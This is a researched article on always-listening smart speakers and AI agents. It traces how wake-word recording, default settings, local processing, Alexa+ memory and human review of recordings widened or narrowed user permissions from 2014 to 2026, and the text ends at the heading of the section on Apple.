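# Always-listening assistants and permission creep: what the smart speaker record suggests about AI agents

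## How a smart speaker listens, and what counts as permission creep

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. People use it to talk to a voice assistant, which is software that answers spoken questions and carries out spoken commands, such as setting a timer or dimming a light. Amazon introduced the Echo, with its assistant Alexa, in 2014, and Google, Apple and several Chinese companies have also sold smart speakers. Worldwide sales reached 147 million in 2019, according to *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Each speaker was meant to wait for a wake word, a word or phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", and to begin recording only after someone said it.

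That limit is a permission, which is anything a user has allowed a product to collect, keep, share or do. Permission creep is the gradual widening of a product's permissions without the user making a new decision about all of them together. Smart speakers have been in homes for more than a decade, long enough to see what happened to the original limit. The same question now arises for AI agents, which can read a person's email and calendar and act for them.

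### One request, from the microphone to the archive

Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018), a paper for business customers, follows the request "Alexa, what is the weather in Menlo Park?" through the company's systems.

The microphones are on before the person speaks. The Echo keeps a short stretch of sound in temporary memory and continuously overwrites it, and Amazon says none of it reaches permanent storage on the device. Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant* gives the length of these snippets as a few seconds. A button on the Echo disconnects the microphones. Amazon designed the circuit to power either the microphones or the button's red light, never both, so the microphones have no power when the red light is on.

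A small program on the device checks the buffered sound for the wake word. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took control of a first-generation Echo and decrypted its traffic to see how this works. The program gives each candidate sound a score between 0 and 1. In normal use, the Echo accepted anything above 0.57 as the wake word. It treated scores from 0.1 to 0.57 as near misses, sending no audio and leaving its light off. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or carrying a call.

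Once a sound passes the Echo's wake-word threshold, the light ring turns blue and the upload begins. The audio starts slightly before the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues measured about half a second, and according to a Google help page archived in October 2021, the recordings Google saves can include audio from "a few seconds before." Amazon's servers then check the same audio with a larger, more accurate detector, a step the company added in May 2017. If the servers find no wake word, they signal the Echo to stop. Otherwise the stream continues until the software classifies the request as finished.

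Speech recognition software then produces several candidate transcripts, among them "watt is the whether in men lo park", and gives each a confidence score. Amazon acts on the best one, stores it and shows it to the user in the Alexa app. Another program reduces the sentence to an intent (weather) and its details (a place and a time), and Amazon also stores data from this step for machine learning. The request then goes to a "skill", an add-on that supplies the answer and often belongs to an outside developer. The skill receives the place and the time but no voice recording. An outside developer also sees a code instead of the customer's Amazon identity. Each skill gets a different code, so two developers cannot use the codes to work out that they share a customer.

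By the time the person hears the forecast, Amazon has a recording, a transcript, an interpretation and the text of the reply. According to the 2018 paper, Amazon uses the stored speech to respond to the customer and to train its systems. Owners can set recordings and transcripts to be deleted after 3 or 18 months, according to Amazon's undated customer FAQ, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. If they choose to save no recordings, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation. Even after deletion, Amazon may keep and use systems that have already learned from the data.

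A person may also hear or read the request through human review, in which employees or contractors listen to, transcribe or label users' recordings. Amazon says people review "an extremely small sample" of interactions, and gives the example of a reviewer noticing that Alexa mistook Austin for Boston. The EDPB treats this work as unavoidable because somebody has to label the training data and correct the errors.

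### Where a false activation enters

The wake word detector estimates a probability, so it can miss a wake word or mistake another sound for one. A lower probability threshold means fewer misses but more false detections. The EDPB notes that when a server runs a second check, developers tend to set the device's threshold fairly low so that the speaker almost always responds to the wake word, and rely on the server to reject false detections.

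A false activation is a recording that started although nobody said the wake word. Apple gives "seriously" and "cereal" as examples of words that can set off devices listening for "Hey Siri". Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* uses the term "false wake" and includes cases where a voice on the radio or television really does say "Alexa", while Schönherr and colleagues use "accidental trigger" only for words and sounds unrelated to the wake word. Counts from different sources therefore don't always measure the same thing.

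The server's check limits the harm from a false activation but can't prevent it, because the server can only examine audio that has already left the house. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues studied uploaded at least one to two seconds of speech even when the servers rejected the sound. When the servers also mistook the sound for the wake word, the upload could easily run to ten seconds or more. Barrett and Liccardi's *Accidental Wiretaps* treats such recordings as made without the consent of the people in the room, and the EDPB considers it "highly unlikely" that an accidental activation could count as valid consent.

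A smart speaker is always listening but not always recording, because its microphones feed the detector all day and the device discards nearly all the audio within seconds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Uses of Audio Sensors in Connected Devices* (2017) sorts devices into manual, "always ready" and "always on", and classes voice assistants as "always ready" because they send nothing out before the wake phrase. Schönherr and colleagues independently confirmed that their Echo sent microphone audio to Amazon only while its light was on, and their analysis of network traffic suggested the same for the other assistants they tested. The exception was a speaker from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which seemed to upload near misses with its light off.

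The boundary between listening and recording also depends on software, which the company can change after the sale. Follow-Up Mode, for example, lets an Alexa user make further requests without repeating the wake word. Amazon turns it on when a customer joins Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant. Malkin, Egelman and Wagner, in *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices*, expect assistants to replace wake words with continuous listening.

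### Permission creep, function creep and ordinary features

The older term, function creep, in everyday use means the gradual use of data or a system for purposes beyond its original one. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase and that none had analysed it. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because the result differs in kind from the original, and imperceptible because each step looks like more of the same. On Koops's analysis, people who call something function creep are pointing out such a change and demanding the debate that did not take place when it happened.

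In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz objects that this treats repurposing as an exception. He argues that companies build data systems to be repurposed, and that anyone who complains of creep assumes somebody had the authority to set the proper purpose. The objection has some force for smart speakers. Amazon's 2018 paper already listed training as one use of a weather request, so Amazon could say that training was always part of the proper activity.

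Permission creep is instead measured against what the user allowed. That makes it easier to check, since old settings pages and privacy policies show what a user could have agreed to at a given date. The two kinds of creep often occur together, but either can occur alone. Kornweitz mentions a system for controlling workers' access to company grounds that an employer might later use to track attendance. That is function creep, even though the workers may never have been able to grant or refuse permission. Conversely, a speaker that began sending a full minute of sound with every request, only to answer more accurately, would widen its permissions without changing its function.

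The baseline also has a weakness, because a household includes people who never agreed to anything. The EDPB distinguishes registered users from visitors and family members who knowingly talk to someone else's speaker, and from "accidental users" who activate it without realizing it. A registered owner's decision can make a change legitimate for the owner while leaving it as unwelcome as before to everyone else in the room.

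A feature that the user knowingly adds also widens a product's permissions, but it is not permission creep, because the user sees what the feature will collect or do and chooses to switch it on. A long series of these decisions is harder to classify. Someone may approve a shopping feature one year, a calendar link the next and a voice profile after that, understanding each one but never considering what the three reveal together. This can count as permission creep under the definition, because the user never decided on the combined permissions, though it is milder than a change the company makes by itself.

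### Four questions for judging a change

The same four questions apply to any change to a product's permissions, whether it widens or narrows them. Amazon's handling of the Menlo Park weather request in 2018 provides example answers.

1. *What does the product capture?* The sentence, a fraction of a second before it, and any other voices or noise within reach of the microphones.
2. *Who receives it?* Amazon receives the audio. If an outside developer runs the weather skill, the developer receives the content of the request.
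3. *What do they use it for?* Answering, and training Amazon's systems. The EDPB lists two further purposes that are common among voice assistants: identifying people by their voices, and profiling them for personalised content or advertising.
4. *Who has to act to prevent it?* The user, who has to find the recording and delete it, or else mute the microphones beforehand.

A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. An opt-in practice stays off until the user turns it on, while an opt-out practice runs until the user turns it off. A company can switch a practice from opt-in to opt-out without changing its description of what it collects, and the switch will mostly affect people who never open the settings.

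One change can also reduce what a company captures in one way and increase it in another. Amazon's 2017 server check reduced what the company captured by cutting false recordings short. But if a maker then lowers the threshold on the device, relying on the server to catch errors, the device will upload short unwanted recordings more often.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a speaker maker offers a feature that detects a crying baby. The owner reads in the app that the speaker will analyse sound all night and send a ten-second clip to her phone when it hears crying, and she switches the feature on. The speaker now captures more than before, but this is an ordinary feature because she chose this use, and the feature would have stayed off if she had done nothing. It would become permission creep if the maker later treated that choice as consent to lengthen the clips to an hour or keep them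 to train other products.

In the second case, a company has stored several years of voice requests to answer its customers and improve its speech recognition. It then revises its privacy policy and starts using the old recordings to estimate each speaker's mood for advertisers. (The EDPB mentions patented technology for inferring emotional states from the voice.) The microphones pick up nothing new, so someone who checked only what they record would miss the change. But the recordings have a new use, advertisers may now receive the results, and customers have to find an opt-out to prevent it. This is both function creep and permission creep. If the company had instead asked each customer and used only the recordings of those who agreed, it might still be function creep in Koops's sense, since the system would be doing something different in kind, but it would not be permission creep, because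 those customers would have made a fresh decision.

In the third case, the maker removes a setting. A speaker had an option to process requests on the device, so that no audio left the house. The maker withdraws this option in a software update and tells its customers by email. The company now receives audio from owners who had chosen the option, and they can prevent this only by muting the speaker or giving it up. "Function creep" fits badly because the purpose is still to answer requests. The change is still permission creep, because these owners were told about it but did not decide to allow it. Owners who never used the option send the same audio as before, but they have lost a way to refuse, which shows up only under the fourth question.

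### Agents, memory and tools

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending an email or running a command on a computer, as well as answer questions. Its permissions differ from those of the early speakers because it has persistent memory, which keeps information about a user for later sessions, and tool access, which lets it read from or act in other services such as email, calendars, files and payments. Alexa has moved some way in this direction. Amazon states that Alexa may remember that a user likes Thai food and use this when the user later asks for restaurants, and that it draws on notes, calendars, emails and linked accounts. With Alexa+, Amazon may also pass relevant details of earlier conversations to a skill's developer. In Amazon's example, a user who has talked about snorkelling gear and beaches asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and the skill receives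 the user's holiday plans as well as their taste in music. Human review also continues, since Google states in the privacy notice for its Gemini apps, updated in May 2026, that reviewers see some of the data. The four questions still apply, but the first two cover more. The data an agent captures includes whatever it can open in a mailbox or folder, with no wake word to signal when it does so, and the recipients include every service in which it acts.

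## What the companies' own settings and announcements show, 2014 to 2026

Amazon, Google and Apple have left a partial record of their permissions in settings pages, terms of use and product announcements. The table lists the main changes from the launch of the Echo to October 2026, leaving out human review. The last column shows which of the four questions each change affects: what the product captures, who receives it, what they use it for, and who has to act to prevent it. Changes to how long a company keeps recordings count under the fourth question, because automatic deletion means the user doesn't have to delete them. "By" before a date means the change was in place by then and may have been made earlier.

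| Date | Company | Change | Direction | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Amazon | Launches the Echo, which streams audio after a wake word or button press; Amazon keeps the recordings | Starting point | – |
| By June 2019 | Amazon | Alexa learns to recognise household members' voices unless the owner turns this off | Wider | Use, who must act |
| By June 2019 | Amazon | Alexa Guard listens for alarms and breaking glass if the owner sets it up | Wider, by choice | Capture |
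| August 2019 | Apple | Announces that it will stop keeping Siri recordings by default | Narrower | Who must act |
| September 2019 | Google | States that it does not save Assistant recordings by default, and promises to delete most older ones | Narrower | Who must act |
| June 2020 | Google | Sets new accounts to delete recordings after 18 months | Narrower | Who must act |
| August 2020 | Google | Turns off the saving of recordings until each user opts in | Narrower | Who must act |
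| September 2020 | Amazon | Lets customers choose to save no recordings, but goes on saving them by default | Narrower, by choice | Who must act |
| June 2021 | Amazon | Turns on Sidewalk, which shares owners' internet connections with nearby devices | Wider | Use, who must act |
| September 2021 | Amazon | Announces an option to process requests on some Echo devices | Narrower, by choice | Who receives |
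| From February 2025 | Amazon | Introduces Alexa+, with more memory and access to email | Wider, partly by choice | All four |
| March 2025 | Amazon | Withdraws the option to process requests on the device | Wider | Who receives, who must act |
| From October 2025 | Google | Replaces Google Assistant with Gemini on home speakers | Unclear | – |
| By May 2026 | Amazon | Describes voice recognition only for people who set it up | Narrower | Use, who must act |
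| By May 2026 | Amazon | Adds "sensory data" from its devices to the information it keeps | Wider | Capture |
| October 2026 | Amazon | Launches Bee wearables that process conversation without a wake word | Wider, by choice | Capture, use |

### The limits of a published record

Published settings show what a company told its customers, but they cannot establish why the company made a change or how its devices behaved, which has to be measured.

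These records can also miss changes that nobody announced. In September 2019 Google stated that it did not save Assistant recordings by default, but it did not date the policy. When VentureBeat published *Google Assistant no longer saves voice recordings by default*, it had asked Google when the policy changed and was waiting for details. Gaps in old pages are also ambiguous. The Alexa questions and answers that Amazon published in June 2019 have no entry on advertising. In the current version, Amazon explains that someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels may then get advertisements for cleaning products. Amazon may have started this advertising in between, or it may only have started to explain it.

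Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2020) and *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) both allow the company to change or discontinue any part of Alexa without notice, and to amend the agreement by posting new text on its website. Customers accept the new text by continuing to use Alexa, and they accept it for everyone else who uses the account. They can therefore agree to every expansion of Amazon's permissions without ever making a decision about one.

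### From the first Echo to the 2026 terms

Anderson (2014) reported for the Associated Press that Amazon sold the first Echo only to people who requested one by email, for $199, or $99 for members of Prime, its paid loyalty programme. Owners could buy nothing through it except digital music. Amazon described the Echo as "always on" and said it began working as soon as it heard the wake word (quoted in GBH's *Amazon wants to put a listening speaker in your home*, 2014). In a press release three years later, Amazon (2017) called it "always ready" instead.

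The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security organisation, quotes an early version of the Echo's terms of use on its website. Under those terms, the speaker streamed audio after the wake word, after a press of its wake button, or while someone held down the talk button on its remote control. Amazon kept the voice input, along with playlists and to-do and shopping lists, "to respond to your requests and improve our services". Amazon therefore claimed the right early on to keep recordings and learn from them, and promised limits only on when recording would start.

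Amazon's stated uses of the data have since broadened. In June 2019 the company said it used requests to train its speech recognition and language understanding systems. It now says it uses them to train "Amazon's machine learning models", and that it may use Alexa interactions to improve other products, such as its shop's search system. Someone who bought an Echo in 2019 and never opened the settings has made no new decision about these uses. This change fits the definition of permission creep, unless the newer wording only describes more fully what Amazon was already doing.

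The list of information Amazon keeps has also grown. In December 2020 the terms gave voice inputs, playlists and lists as examples. By May 2026 Amazon had added typed messages, shopping history, information from linked services such as email, and "sensory data from your Alexa Enabled Products", which it does not define in the terms. Some newer Echo devices can detect people as well as speech. Those with cameras report to Amazon when a person is nearby or facing the screen. Others can use ultrasound, and in some cases wifi signals, to detect that someone is in the room. Amazon enables this presence detection by default on devices that support it, although a device emits ultrasound only while a feature that needs it is on. The device does the analysis itself and sends Amazon a signal that someone is there, but no audio.

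Buying through Alexa went from an exception to a default. By June 2019, Prime members could order goods from Amazon by voice. Under the 2026 terms, Alexa enables purchases by default, including subscriptions and goods from other sellers, and charges them to the customer's usual payment method. Customers can require a spoken confirmation code or turn voice purchasing off. For children's skills, an adult must approve each voice purchase from Amazon by default.

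The wake word rule still applies, but with more exceptions. In both 2019 and 2026, Amazon answered no to the question "Is Alexa recording all my conversations?" The 2019 answer described one exception, the detection of alarms and breaking glass. The 2026 answer adds Follow Up Mode, which lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word. On some Echo devices with screens, a person who faces the camera can also interrupt Alexa without saying the wake word. Amazon warns that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up request, which is a new way for a recording to start accidentally.

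### Voice profiles and household sounds

Amazon narrowed one of its more intrusive defaults. In 2019 Alexa could learn to recognise the people in a household without anyone setting up a profile, by building a model of each person's voice from recordings. The owner could turn this off, and Amazon deleted a model if Alexa had not heard the voice for three years. The December 2020 terms still describe automatic recognition, but the 2026 terms describe only a "voice ID" that a user creates and that Amazon deletes after 18 months without use. If practice followed the wording, voice recognition moved from opt-out to opt-in. The change most benefited relatives and regular visitors, who might never have seen the owner's settings. Visual ID, which recognises faces, has required people to enrol from the start, according to Engadget's *Amazon is adding offline voice recognition to Alexa devices*, a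 report on Amazon's September 2021 product launch.

Listening for household sounds has always been an opt-in feature. In 2019, Alexa Guard listened for smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass, but only after the owner had selected the sounds and set the speaker to "Away". When it detected one, it uploaded a clip for the owner to hear. Owners with a compatible alarm system could also forward the clip to a security company. Amazon now offers alarm detection through a paid subscription, Emergency Assist. Separately, owners can have the speaker perform an automated action when it hears a sound they have selected, such as snoring or coughing, at times they have set. Snoring is more personal than a smoke alarm, but the speaker doesn't store or upload any audio for these automated actions.

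### Two answers to the question of saving recordings

Google and Amazon both changed how they keep recordings in 2019 and 2020, and ended up with opposite defaults.

After the 2019 controversy over human review, Google apologised and set out its policy in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*. It did not save Assistant recordings by default, but users could opt in. Google would soon delete "the vast majority" of those users' recordings older than a few months. It also promised a control for how readily a speaker reacts to "Hey Google", so that owners could reduce false activations. According to Android Central's *Google resumes human review of Assistant recordings with a major change* (2020), Google automatically deletes recordings after 18 months for accounts created after 24 June 2020, while people with older accounts have to choose automatic deletion themselves.

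In August 2020 Google went further. It emailed users that it had turned off the setting for saving audio, 9to5Google reported. People who had been saving recordings, whether on purpose or because they had never checked the setting, had to turn it back on to continue. This is the reverse of permission creep, because Google gave up a permission it already had and asked users to decide again. The change applied only to new audio, according to *Google, Promising Privacy, Asks Voice Assistant Users to Join Audio Review Program* (2020). The setting was still off by default in July 2026, according to Google's help page *Manage audio recordings in your Web & App Activity*.

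Apple announced in August 2019 that it would by default stop keeping recordings of requests to Siri, its voice assistant, but would still use computer-generated transcripts. In 2021 it moved Siri's speech recognition onto the iPhone.

Amazon gave customers more choices about stored recordings but kept the same default. In June 2019 it kept recordings until the customer deleted them, either in the app or by saying "Alexa, delete everything I said today", a command the customer first had to enable. By September 2020 customers could have recordings deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months. That month Amazon added an option to save no recordings, which it announced in *Alexa makes privacy even easier*. By default, Amazon still saved every recording until the customer deleted it, as Trusted Reviews explained in a guide to the settings.

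Amazon executive Toni Reid defended this default in an interview with GeekWire. She said that data helps improve the service and that turning storage off for everyone would be "in some ways making the decision for them". But leaving it on also makes the decision for people who never open the settings. The default determines whether their inaction disadvantages them or the company. To reach these people, Amazon promised to email all Alexa customers about their privacy settings before the end of 2020, and to repeat the email periodically.

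Google's default may not last, because Google is replacing the product it applies to. In August 2025 Google announced that Gemini, its AI model, would replace Google Assistant on its home speakers and displays, and it opened early access that October. The "off unless you choose to turn it on" promise appears on a help page about Google Assistant, where Google also warns that other settings may cause recordings to be saved elsewhere. Gemini's apps have a separate privacy notice. Google may handle the audio just as before, but a household that made its choice under Google Assistant can't assume that the choice carries over.

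### Sidewalk

Amazon Sidewalk, a wireless network announced in September 2019, gave Echo speakers a new use. Echo speakers and devices from Ring, Amazon's home security brand, share a little of their owner's internet connection with other devices nearby, so a neighbour's light or lost-item tracker can stay connected when it is out of reach of the neighbour's own wifi. SiliconANGLE (2021) noted that when Amazon described the network again a year after the announcement, it emphasised connecting devices around one's own house and was less clear about neighbours' wifi.

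On 8 June 2021 Amazon turned Sidewalk on for everyone with an eligible device who had not opted out. According to How-To Geek's *What is Amazon Sidewalk and should you disable it*, each device shares up to 80 kilobits per second, which Amazon put at about one-fortieth of what high-definition video needs. Snopes' *Is Amazon Sidewalk Going To Share Wi-Fi with Neighbors Without Permission?* lists five steps for turning it off in the Alexa app. According to Amazon's current questions and answers, Sidewalk is still on by default for eligible devices.

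Sidewalk let Amazon use its customers' internet connections, and the approximate location of their devices, to serve other people. It had nothing to do with voice recordings. The Alexa terms of December 2020, six months before the launch, do not mention Sidewalk. Somebody who had bought an Echo in 2018 to play music became part of a neighbourhood network without doing anything, which is both function creep and permission creep.

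There is a reasonable case for enrolling households by default. A shared network is useful only if it has many members, and an opt-in version might never have covered enough streets to work. Each household also gives up little. But this case depends on the network needing people who had not decided to join, and the same reasoning would support almost any feature that works better with more participants.

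### The end of "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

In September 2020 Amazon introduced an Echo whose AZ1 chip, developed with the semiconductor company MediaTek, could process voice commands on the speaker. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon builds custom AZ1 ‘neural edge’ processor into its new Echo speaker* (2020) described the benefit as faster answers. A year later Amazon presented local processing as a privacy feature. Customers in the United States would be able to have their commands processed on the device, which would then delete the audio.

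An older feature, Local Voice Control, let some Echo devices switch lights and plugs while the internet was down, but the devices uploaded the recordings once the connection returned. The new setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", kept the audio of ordinary requests in the house.

Three devices could do the processing. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* lists the Echo Show 10, the Echo Show 15 and the fourth-generation Echo Dot, and adds that the setting worked only in the United States, on devices set to English. Amazon's help text, reprinted in the weblog post *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, lists the larger fourth-generation Echo instead of the Dot. The help text is probably right, since Engadget also named the fourth-generation Echo when the feature was announced. According to the help text, several Echo Dots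 could also use the setting, but only if one of the three more capable devices was on the same home network, which may explain the confusion.

Even when customers chose the setting, Alexa still uploaded audio for calls, messages and announcements, for setting up a voice ID, and for Alexa Guard. They also lost some features, including live translation and a reading aid for children.

In March 2025 Amazon told people who had enabled the setting, by email, that it would end later that month. In the email, reprinted in Boing Boing's *No more opting out of Alexa getting your voice recordings for AI* (2025), Amazon explained that it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". On 28 March Amazon moved the remaining users to the "Don't save recordings" setting. Their speakers would now send audio to Amazon, which would delete it after processing.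 Amazon would also delete any recordings it had saved earlier.

Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, reported that the switch would also disable voice ID for these customers. Under the old setting, they could have a voice ID by uploading only the recordings that taught Alexa their voice. Now they had to let Amazon save their recordings or do without voice ID. The Conversation (2025) counted this as a second privacy feature that Amazon had disabled. But the link between storage and voice recognition seems to predate 2025. The Trusted Reviews guide had already warned that people who refused storage would lose their "voice profiles", the earlier name for voice IDs. In 2025, refusing storage and losing voice ID as a result became the strictest setting available.

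The reason for the withdrawal is harder to establish. Jackson took it as a sign that Amazon was collecting more voice data to train its AI. That is doubtful for these customers, because Amazon moved them to a setting that deletes the audio, although it keeps the transcripts for a time and may use them to improve its services. Jackson also cited the $25 billion that the division that makes the Echo had reportedly lost between 2017 and 2021. Amazon's own explanation, that large AI models need more computing power than a speaker has, is plausible. But it doesn't explain why people who wanted only timers and weather forecasts from the original Alexa couldn't keep the old setting. Maintaining that setting would have cost Amazon money, and few people were using it.

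The number of customers who used the setting is the most disputed part of the story. Amazon told reporters that it was less than 0.03%, and that the company was concentrating on the privacy tools "that our customers use most". On this reading, there was little demand for a strong privacy option that Amazon had offered for more than three years, and withdrawing it affected almost nobody.

The other reading is that few people could use the setting and fewer knew about it. Amazon had limited it to three models, one country and one language, and had left it off by default. The blogger who reprinted the help text owned an Echo Dot that supported the setting but had never heard of it. The 0.03% figure also depends on whom Amazon counted. If it was a share of all customers, and only one in fifty had a suitable device, then 1.5% of those who could have chosen the setting did so, which is still a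 small minority. It could also be a fair number of people, since 0.03% of 100 million customers is 30,000.

The figure does not show whether few owners used the setting because they did not want it or because they did not know about it, and both may be true. Amazon has not said what share of eligible owners saw the setting and decided against it, which would help separate the two explanations. The few who did use it had made the kind of deliberate decision that a permission is supposed to record. Amazon notified them and then overrode that decision, so they could keep their audio at home only by muting the speaker or no longer using it.

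In October 2026 Amazon (2026) announced a more capable Echo Dot, with a newer chip, the AZ3, that runs AI on the device to detect conversation and filter out background noise. Amazon has not restored the option to keep requests on the device.

### Alexa+

Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025, a few weeks before it withdrew local processing. Alexa+ is free for all Prime members, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). Amazon said in October 2026 that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using the new Alexa, and that they talked to it two to three times as much as before.

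The new version remembers more and can do more. A customer can ask Alexa to remember a fact, though Amazon warns that anyone who uses the household's devices may be able to access these notes. Alexa can read documents and emails that the customer shares and turn the dates in them into calendar events. Customers who link an email account can have Alexa write and send messages. Amazon then stores content from their emails, such as contacts and upcoming events, and uses it to provide, improve and personalise its services. Alexa can also buy goods. It can book a restaurant table through an outside developer's skill, and the customer can allow Amazon to share a name and email address with that skill.

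Amazon's deletion controls have not kept up with this growth. Amazon built the original controls around voice recordings, and a customer who deletes a recording expects the information to go with it. With Alexa+, much of the information exists in other forms, so even after a customer deletes their recordings and transcripts, Amazon may still hold notes, shared documents, records of what Alexa did and the products the customer searched for. If the customer deletes a shared document, Amazon may keep a summary or the text it extracted.

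Whether Alexa+ counts as permission creep depends on the feature. Customers clearly choose to link an email account or share a document. But joining Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode, the default that best fits the definition because it stays on after a customer leaves. Someone who tries Alexa+ for a week and returns to the old assistant will have a speaker that needs the wake word less often than before, unless they find the setting and turn it off.

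The hardware is changing in the same direction. The Echo Studio with Home Camera, which Amazon announced in October 2026, can recognise a cereal box that someone holds up and help reorder it. The owner can also look into the room from the Alexa app while away. Amazon sells the Echo Studio without a camera for $30 less, so in this case buyers can avoid the wider permission.

### Bee

The Bee wearables have no wake word. In 2025 Amazon bought the company that makes them, and on 15 October 2026 it announced two new models (Amazon, 2026). The Bee Frontier goes on the wrist or clips to clothing, and the Bee Eclipse attaches to the back of a phone. They cost $75 and $100, plus a subscription of about $12 a month, according to *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations* (Dotson, 2026). When the user turns one on, it processes the conversation around it and produces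 summaries, reminders and to-do lists.

Wearers can connect Bee to Gmail, Google Calendar, Microsoft Outlook and Apple's health data. They can also connect it to Alexa+, and then ask a speaker at home what a friend recommended that afternoon. If they connect it to Amazon's shop, the Amazon home page can show product recommendations based on things they mention in conversation. In one of Amazon's examples, the product is dish soap the wearer said they would buy.

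Amazon describes several safeguards. Bee processes audio as it arrives and then deletes it, so there are no recordings to play back or share. A button turns the microphone on and off, a light shows when it is on, and the wearer can set the device to switch off after a few minutes of silence. Each time Bee starts recording a call, it prompts the wearer to get permission from the other people on the line.

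Deleting the audio protects customers more than the Echo's default, under which Amazon keeps recordings until the customer removes them. But it protects the content of a conversation less than the sound, because the summaries remain, and they are the reason to buy the device. One press of the button can also record a whole dinner, while a wake word starts the recording of a single request.

The buyer chooses the device, turns it on and decides which accounts to connect, but Dotson reports that privacy advocates doubt whether this control does enough for bystanders. A friend at the table who doesn't want to end up in a summary has to notice the light, know what it means and ask the wearer to press the button.

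## What reviewers and leaked recordings revealed

The companies behind voice assistants said openly that they used recordings to improve the assistants. Between April and August 2019, four news organisations reported that this work at Amazon, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook included people listening to the recordings. Most of the sources were the listeners themselves, who could describe what happened to a recording after it reached the company. Neither a settings page nor a test of the device would reveal this.

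### Why the companies needed listeners

Speech recognition software learns from recordings that people have transcribed correctly. It still makes errors, which someone who knows the language has to notice and label. For example, it can mistake the French *avec sa* ("with his" or "with her") for "Alexa" and the Spanish *hecho* ("fact") for "Echo", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019).

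Google's reviewers logged in to a secure tool and worked through a list of clips, each with a software-drafted transcript. According to VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, they noted whether the speaker was a man, woman or child, and wrote out every cough and audible comma. Microsoft's contractors saw several machine translations of a phrase from a Skype call, and chose the best or wrote their own. Apple called the work "grading". Its graders judged whether the user had meant to wake Siri, and whether Siri had heard the request accurately and responded appropriately, according to Apple's *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019).

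The question about waking Siri helps explain why reviewers heard false activations. To teach a detector which sounds to ignore, a company needs examples of sounds it wrongly accepted and a person to confirm the errors. This made the recordings that users had least reason to expect among the most useful to engineers.

Two Amazon reviewers in Bucharest said they worked nine hours a day and reviewed as many as 1,000 clips a shift, or one every 32 seconds. A former Siri contractor also reported more than 1,000 a shift, while one Google contractor transcribed about 1,000 a week, according to Fox News. *Apple Contractors “Regularly Hear Confidential Details” on Siri Recordings* (2019) quotes an El País report that suggests Apple's contractors received a monthly salary and Google's were paid by the recording.

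### Amazon, April 2019

Bloomberg's report, *Is Anyone Listening to You on Alexa?* (2019), drew on accounts from seven people who had worked on Alexa's review programme and signed nondisclosure agreements. They described a team of employees and contractors in Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Most of the work was dull. For example, one man in Boston searched stored recordings for phrases such as "Taylor Swift" and marked that the speaker meant the musician. But reviewers also heard a woman singing in the shower and a child screaming for help, and two of them believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance, they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere.

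One source said that each reviewer transcribed as many as 100 recordings a day that had started by accident or without a wake word. If a reviewer handled 1,000 clips a shift, that would be up to a tenth of them. But both numbers are maximums and may come from different people doing different work.

Amazon said its reviewers had no direct access to information that could identify a person or account. A screenshot seen by Bloomberg showed no full name or address but did include an account number, the customer's first name and the device's serial number. In *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*, Price (2019) relayed a second Bloomberg report, from 24 April, that some team members could see customers' geographic coordinates and find their homes with ordinary mapping software.

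Before the report, Amazon had told customers that it used their requests "to train our speech recognition and natural language understanding systems", without mentioning human reviewers. Customers could stop Amazon from using their recordings to develop new features, but the company said reviewers might still analyse those recordings by hand.

### Google, July 2019

The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS had better evidence because a reviewer working for a Google subcontractor gave its journalists access to more than 1,000 recordings in Dutch. The journalists used addresses spoken in the recordings to find some of the people and played the audio to them. One man recognised his own voice, and a couple recognised their son and grandchild. Google had replaced usernames with serial numbers, but this did little to protect people who said their addresses aloud. Reviewers also often learned who was speaking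 when they looked up unfamiliar names on Google and Facebook to check the spelling.

In 153 of the clips, nobody had clearly said "Okay Google". They included bedroom conversations, arguments and professional phone calls. People often mistake this share, about 15%, for a false activation rate. The clips came from one source and one language, and VRT NWS reported that Google sent reviewers commands its software had trouble processing, which would tend to raise the share of accidental recordings. Google also says the Assistant immediately deletes audio when it detects an accidental activation, which could lower the share. The clips show that private conversations reached reviewers, but not how often a speaker in an ordinary home records one by accident.

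Google confirmed the practice in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*, but said a reviewer had violated its data security policies by leaking recordings. It also said it directed reviewers to transcribe only speech addressed to Google and to leave out background conversations. This rule limits what reviewers write down, but they still have to listen to a clip to know whether it applies.

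Google's terms had disclosed that it stored recordings, but MIT Technology Review (2019) pointed out that its privacy policy page did not mention human listeners. A video from Google's Dutch office had assured customers that nobody was eavesdropping on them.

### Apple, July 2019

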